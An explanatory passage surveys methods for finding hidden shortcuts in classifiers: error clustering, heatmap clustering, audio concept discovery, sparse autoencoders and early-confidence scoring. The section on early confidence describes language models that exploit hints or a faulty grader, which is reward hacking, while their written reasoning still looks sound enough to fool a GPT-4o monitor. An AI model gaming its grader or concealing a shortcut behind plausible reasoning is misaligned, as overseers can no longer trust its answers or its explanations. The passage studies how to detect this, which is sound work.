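The developers then check whether the scanner is responsible. This is easy with tissue slides because the same slide can go through both machines. They rescan the 200 tumour slides from scanner B on scanner A. The classifier now finds 27 tumours it had missed and misses 3 it had found, which raises its score from 164 to 188. As a control, they also rescan the slides on scanner B, and the score changes only from 164 to 163. Changing the scanner therefore raises accuracy by about 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 17.

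Most of the 36 missed tumours were overrides, because the classifier recognised 27 of them once the scanner changed. It missed the other 9 on both scanners, so those errors need another explanation. Refitting the last layer on balanced slides may be enough to correct the overrides. The developers would then have to test the new version on slides from new patients with the same threshold. If its true accuracy were 93% in each of the four groups, it would have about an 84% chance of passing in all of them.

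## How do you find a shortcut nobody suspected?

The developers of the tumour classifier suspected the scanner, so they knew which slides to collect. Developers often have no particular shortcut in mind. In PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs, about a fifth of the horse pictures have a source tag in the corner, and nobody noticed until researchers checked which pixels a classifier was using.

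When developers have no particular shortcut in mind, they can look for traces one might leave, such as a group of similar mistakes or an answer the model reaches too soon. All of these methods produce candidates that a person then has to interpret.

### Grouping the mistakes

If a network relies on the background, its mistakes should have backgrounds in common. Researchers call a group of examples that share a property a slice, and several methods search held-out data for slices with many errors. Early versions clustered examples by the network's internal features. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) instead used CLIP, a network that places pictures and text in a shared space, so that a photograph of a forest lies near the word "forest".

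Domino first finds each held-out picture's position in this space. It then fits a set of clusters, each with its own typical position, mix of correct labels and mix of network answers. The likelihood that an example comes from cluster j is proportional to

P(j) × P(position | j) × P(label | j)^γ × P(network's answer | j)^γ

In Domino, each cluster tends to contain one kind of mistake, such as waterbirds classified as landbirds, when γ is large, and pictures that look more alike when γ is small. To name a cluster, Domino averages the positions of its pictures, subtracts the average position of their most common class, and looks for the phrase that best matches the remainder. For a cluster of waterbirds pictured in forests, that phrase would ideally be "forest".

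Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases built from photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings. In each case, a model did badly on a known slice of the data because the slice was rare, had many wrong labels or conflicted with a correlation. Domino found the slice in 36% of the cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

With trained models on photographs, CLIP's space gave much better clusters overall than the network's own features, but the gap was far narrower when a correlation caused the errors. Eyuboglu and colleagues' explanation is that a network relying on a correlate probably encodes it in its own features too. For these slices, Domino's clustering did worse than a baseline that only sorted the pictures by correct label and the network's answer.

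Simple sorting can work because the waterbirds that a network calls landbirds may be mostly the ones on land. But this depends on how many of the held-out waterbirds are on land. Suppose a network misclassifies 40% of waterbirds on land and 3% of those on water. If the held-out set has 1,000 waterbirds split evenly between the backgrounds, 93% of the errors are birds on land. If 95% of the waterbirds are on water, as in training, only 41% of the errors are birds on land. Someone looking through those errors would see more water backgrounds than land ones, and would notice the problem only by comparing them with the correctly classified waterbirds, of which about 3% are on land.

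In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) used this harder setting, with held-out Waterbirds pictures that kept the training correlation. Their method works on concept bottleneck models, which predict named properties, called concepts, and then compute the label from those predictions alone. CB-SLICE takes only the misclassified pictures and selects the concepts that most affect the predicted label. It then clusters the pictures by their logits for these concepts and describes each cluster by the concepts that most affect which pictures belong to it.

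For each of the two conflicting groups, Konforti and colleagues took the best-matching cluster and measured how much of it came from that group.

| Share from the correct group | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|
| Ten most typical pictures | 62% | 83% |
| Whole cluster | 24% | 76% |

Both methods ran on the same type of concept bottleneck model. Domino also clusters pictures that the network classified correctly, which may explain part of the difference in the second row.

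CB-SLICE also found a cluster that nobody had planted. It contained landbirds that the model had classified as waterbirds after wrongly predicting the concept "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds, so size is another correlate the model can use.

The method needs concept labels for the training pictures, and it can only identify shortcuts that are on its list of concepts. Konforti and colleagues included the background in their list for Waterbirds, so the method could find the planted shortcut. A list of lung findings would probably not include the hospital's scanner, so the method would miss that shortcut.

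Methods without such a list often produce clusters that are hard to interpret. *FailureAtlas* (2025) attributes this to internal features that mix several properties. *GH-ESD* (2025), which studies models that locate objects in pictures, uses a language model to propose explanations for the failures, then tests them statistically. This makes the results easier to name, but it may miss failures that the proposed explanations don't cover.

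Error clustering also fails if the held-out data contain no examples where the shortcut conflicts with the correct label, as in the original skin-lesion data. A network could rely on patches in that data without making any mistakes that revealed it.

### Grouping the explanations

A classifier that recognises a horse by its source tag gives the right answer, so the tag doesn't show up among its errors. It can show up in a heatmap of the pixels that contributed to the answer. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, computed such heatmaps by starting from the output and dividing it among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn:

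relevance of neuron i = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × relevance of neuron j

Here zᵢⱼ is neuron i's contribution to neuron j in the next layer. If two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2. At the end, the pixels' relevances add up to the original output.

Looking through thousands of heatmaps is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). It computes the heatmaps for a whole class, shrinks them to a common size and clusters them. The clustering also produces eigenvalues, and a large gap between successive ones suggests that the heatmaps fall into well-separated groups. A person then inspects those groups.

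The horse pictures formed four clusters for an older type of classifier. In one, the classifier used the horse and rider, and in another, it used hurdles and other riding equipment. In the remaining two, it used the source tag, in upright pictures for one cluster and wide pictures for the other. Cutting out the tag made the evidence for "horse" much weaker, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

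The researchers already knew about the tag from individual heatmaps. A neural network was a better test of the search, because they had inspected its heatmaps for all 20 classes without finding a problem. SpRAy found a separate cluster of aeroplane pictures in which the network relied on the padding added at the borders to make the pictures square. In aeroplane pictures, this padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

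*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* applied SpRAy to handwritten digits, where half the zeros were red and all other digits were white. The heatmaps for zeros formed two distinct clusters, one for colour and one for shape. A cue that appears in only a few pictures would be harder to find, because it may not form a visible cluster.

SpRAy also leaves much of the interpretation to people. According to *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), the original researchers interpreted the clusters by hand. That paper scales the method up by plotting the results on a two-dimensional map, but someone still has to inspect the map. Even a clear cluster may not show whether the model is relying on a shortcut, since hurdles are poor evidence of a horse for some uses and reasonable evidence for others.

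### Naming the cue in sound recordings

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, automate more of the interpretation. They divide a recording into 0.1-second segments, silence different combinations of them, and measure how the classifier's output changes. They keep only the most important 10% of the recording and have six audio-language models describe it. Another language model reads the descriptions of 30 recordings per class and lists up to five recurring sounds. A sound stays on the final list if at least three of the six models support it.

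To test the method, the researchers trained classifiers to recognise five kinds of sound. In each biased dataset, one kind always occurred with a second sound, such as applause with laughter, and the second sound appeared in no other recordings. They counted a shortcut as learned if the classifier's score fell significantly on recordings without the second sound. The score is the average of the recall (the share correctly recognised) for the target sound and the recall for all other sounds.

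| Target and planted cue | Score with cue | Score without cue | Sounds that the method listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | Laughter, applause |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | Speaking, water splashing |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | Barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

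The classifiers learned four of the five shortcuts, and the method clearly named three of them. For the fourth, in the bird classifier, it listed "continuous sound" instead of wind, which would at least tell someone what to listen for. The dog classifier hadn't learned to use a clock, and the method didn't list one.

Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms on classifiers without a learned shortcut, but they used a lenient standard. None of the lists for these clean classifiers contained the planted cue. A list counted as correct if it included the target sound, whatever else was on it. The list for the clean applause classifier also contained "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion". Crowd noise was common in the applause recordings, the beeps were probably fragments of music, and "explosion" was apparently a wrong description of the applause itself. An auditor would have had to investigate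 all three.

The method's design may also cause it to miss certain shortcuts. The language model must reject sounds that occur in other classes too, so it could discard a cue shared by two classes. A steady hum throughout a recording would also be hard to find, because no short segment would stand out.

### Do explanations help people who don't know what to look for?

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations of a network's answers reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't know about it. They trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs in which one class had a planted cue, either a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to pictures that lacked it changed more than 85% of the answers to the cue's class.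 Networks below 10% served as controls.

The heatmaps highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. In hand X-rays, the similarity between the heatmap and a map showing only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81 for networks that used the tag, depending on the heatmap method, and 0.46 to 0.61 for networks that ignored it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blur.

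Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how much a concept supplied by the user affects the output. When tested for each shortcut, it detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When the researchers supplied only legitimate medical concepts, the results for networks with and without the shortcut were too similar to tell apart.

They then asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model. The table gives the median answers.

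| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warned about possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw heatmap or TCAV explanations were less willing to recommend the shortcut model, but their median answer was still neutral. Only those who had both a warning and TCAV tended to reject it.

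This study doesn't directly test SpRAy, because the participants did not see heatmaps clustered across a whole dataset. Part of the analysis also assumes that the inspector has only pictures without the cue, whereas SpRAy can include pictures with it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to evaluate explanations and concludes that some may work for unknown shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues' result is still a good reason not to rely on someone noticing a problem in a few heatmaps.

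### What the network learns first

Networks often learn shortcuts early, so anything a network learns unusually fast may be a shortcut. Developers could save copies of a network during training and examine what the earliest accurate copy relies on or which examples it gets wrong.

Lim and colleagues provide some support for this idea. They separated the output of a small convolutional network into the patterns that training fits at different speeds, and drew a heatmap for each. The fastest patterns depended on the patch in the corner of handwritten digit images, on the background in Waterbirds, and on the edges of the face or the background, not the hair, in CelebA. These patterns alone would have given someone reason to suspect a shortcut in all three datasets. But Lim and colleagues already knew the shortcuts and weren't testing a detector, so the experiment doesn't provide a false-alarm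 rate.

How quickly a network learns a feature is not a reliable sign of whether that feature is a shortcut. A network can learn the core feature early if it is easy or if pretraining has already made it available. When the shortcut and core feature both have a staircase structure, the network learns parts of them together, so neither stands out. In the Waterbirds experiment with smaller birds, the network first learned to answer "landbird" every time and came to rely on the background later. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that models can prefer a shortcut that isn't inherently easier to learn.

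### Listing the internal features

Another approach is to list what a trained network represents and look for anything irrelevant to the task. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. Many of these features are easier to interpret than neurons.

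In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) repaired a classifier that identified people's professions from short biographies. In its training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The researchers found the features with the most influence on the classifier's answers, read examples of text that activated them, and switched off those that seemed to concern gender. The classifier then relied much more on profession, although they had given it no examples in which gender and profession conflicted.

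The approach works only if the autoencoder separates the shortcut from the core feature and a person recognises the shortcut in the list. An unfamiliar scanner artefact could easily look like meaningless texture. The autoencoder may also be unnecessary. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that sparse autoencoders looked promising for identifying spurious correlations, but that simpler methods could achieve similar results.

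### Confidence that rises too soon

Models that write out their reasoning offer another possible signal. If a model has taken its answer from a hint, it may be confident of that answer before it has done the work. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, interrupt the model after each step and make it start its final answer. They then measure how concentrated its probabilities are for the first token of that answer:

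confidence = Σ p log p

The sum runs over all possible tokens. It is 0 if the model gives one token all the probability, and more negative the more evenly the probability is spread. With two possible tokens, it is −0.69 when they are equally likely and −0.06 when one has a probability of 99%. Zhang and colleagues plot this value throughout the reasoning and use the area under the curve as their score, so a model that concentrates its probability on one token early gets a higher score.

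The experiments used three kinds of shortcut in mathematics and code problems. In the first, the prompt included a Stanford professor's supposed opinion of the answer. In the second, the correct answer was hidden in the prompt, for example as the question's number, and the model learned during training to copy it. In the third, the model was trained with a faulty grader that also accepted certain wrong answers, such as any multiple of 5. An answer counted as a shortcut if it passed only with the hint or the faulty grader.

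The table compares the method with two others on Qwen2.5-3B. In one, GPT-4o reads the model's written reasoning and looks for signs of a problem. The other, TRACE, estimates how much reasoning the model needs before it can pass. The scores are F1, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of shortcuts a method finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Task and shortcut | GPT-4o reads the reasoning | TRACE | Early confidence |
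|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, stated hint | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics, hidden answer | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mathematics, faulty grader | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Code, stated hint | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Code, hidden answer | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Code, faulty grader | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Early confidence did clearly better than reading the reasoning in five of the six settings, which suggests that the written steps often looked sound. On mathematics, early confidence was about as good as TRACE when the model had learned the shortcut in training, and roughly ten times as fast. TRACE did better in some of the mathematics tests on other models, such as the hidden-answer test with Llama-3.2-3B, where it scored 0.94 against 0.89.

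The score of 0.63 for stated hints in code is poor, because flagging every answer would score 0.67 if half the answers were shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that code is harder because its answers are longer, so the distribution they measure is less informative about the whole answer.

A model can also be confident early because the problem is easy. Zhang and colleagues used only difficult mathematics problems, so their results don't show how many false alarms the method would raise on ordinary ones. Early confidence also doesn't identify the cue, so developers would have to compare the flagged questions to find what they have in common. A shortcut that enters late in the reasoning may not produce early confidence.

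### What planted shortcuts can and can't test

Most of these experiments used shortcuts that the researchers had planted or already knew about. Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary model's shortcuts, so nobody can count how many a search has missed. Planting a shortcut gives researchers a known answer to test the search against, and they can check for false alarms by running it on a similar model without that shortcut. They also have to confirm that the model learned the shortcut. For the dog classifier, a method that listed "clock" would have correctly described the data but not the classifier.

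A planted shortcut can make a search method look worse than it is, because the method gets no credit if it finds another real weakness in the model instead. To avoid this, Eyuboglu and colleagues also used simulated models whose errors outside the known slice were random.

More often, planting a shortcut probably makes a search look better. Researchers tend to choose cues that are strong, easy to name and confined to one part of the input. The laughter was in every applause recording in the biased dataset and in none of the others, and the Waterbirds background was already on CB-SLICE's list of concepts. When Adebayo and colleagues planted a blur instead of a tag, the methods did much worse. High detection rates on planted tags and patches may not hold for cues such as image compression or slight differences in brightness.

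### From a candidate to a finding

A cluster of errors isn't necessarily a shortcut. In Domino's test cases, models failed on some slices because the examples were rare and on others because the labels were wrong. CB-SLICE found a cluster of handwritten 3s that the model had misread as 2s, which looks like ordinary confusion between similar shapes. Heatmaps can highlight a tag that has no effect on the answer, and a language model can mistake applause for an explosion.

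Searching through many candidates also produces chance findings. If each of 20 harmless clusters has a 5% chance of looking suspicious, the chance that at least one will is 64%. Developers therefore need to test each candidate on new data and by changing the suspected feature. Lapuschkin and colleagues' experiment with the Ferrari is convincing because adding the tag changed the model's answer.

A search that finds nothing provides limited reassurance. Suppose developers think there is a 50% chance that their model has a hidden weakness, and they use a method that finds 36% of such weaknesses, as Domino did in its tests. Even if the method never raises a false alarm, an empty result only lowers the probability to

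0.5 × 0.64 / (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5) = 39%

A second method with the same detection rate would lower it to 29% if its misses were independent of the first one's. They probably wouldn't be, because a cue that is faint, spread over the whole input or absent from the held-out data is hard to find with several of these methods.
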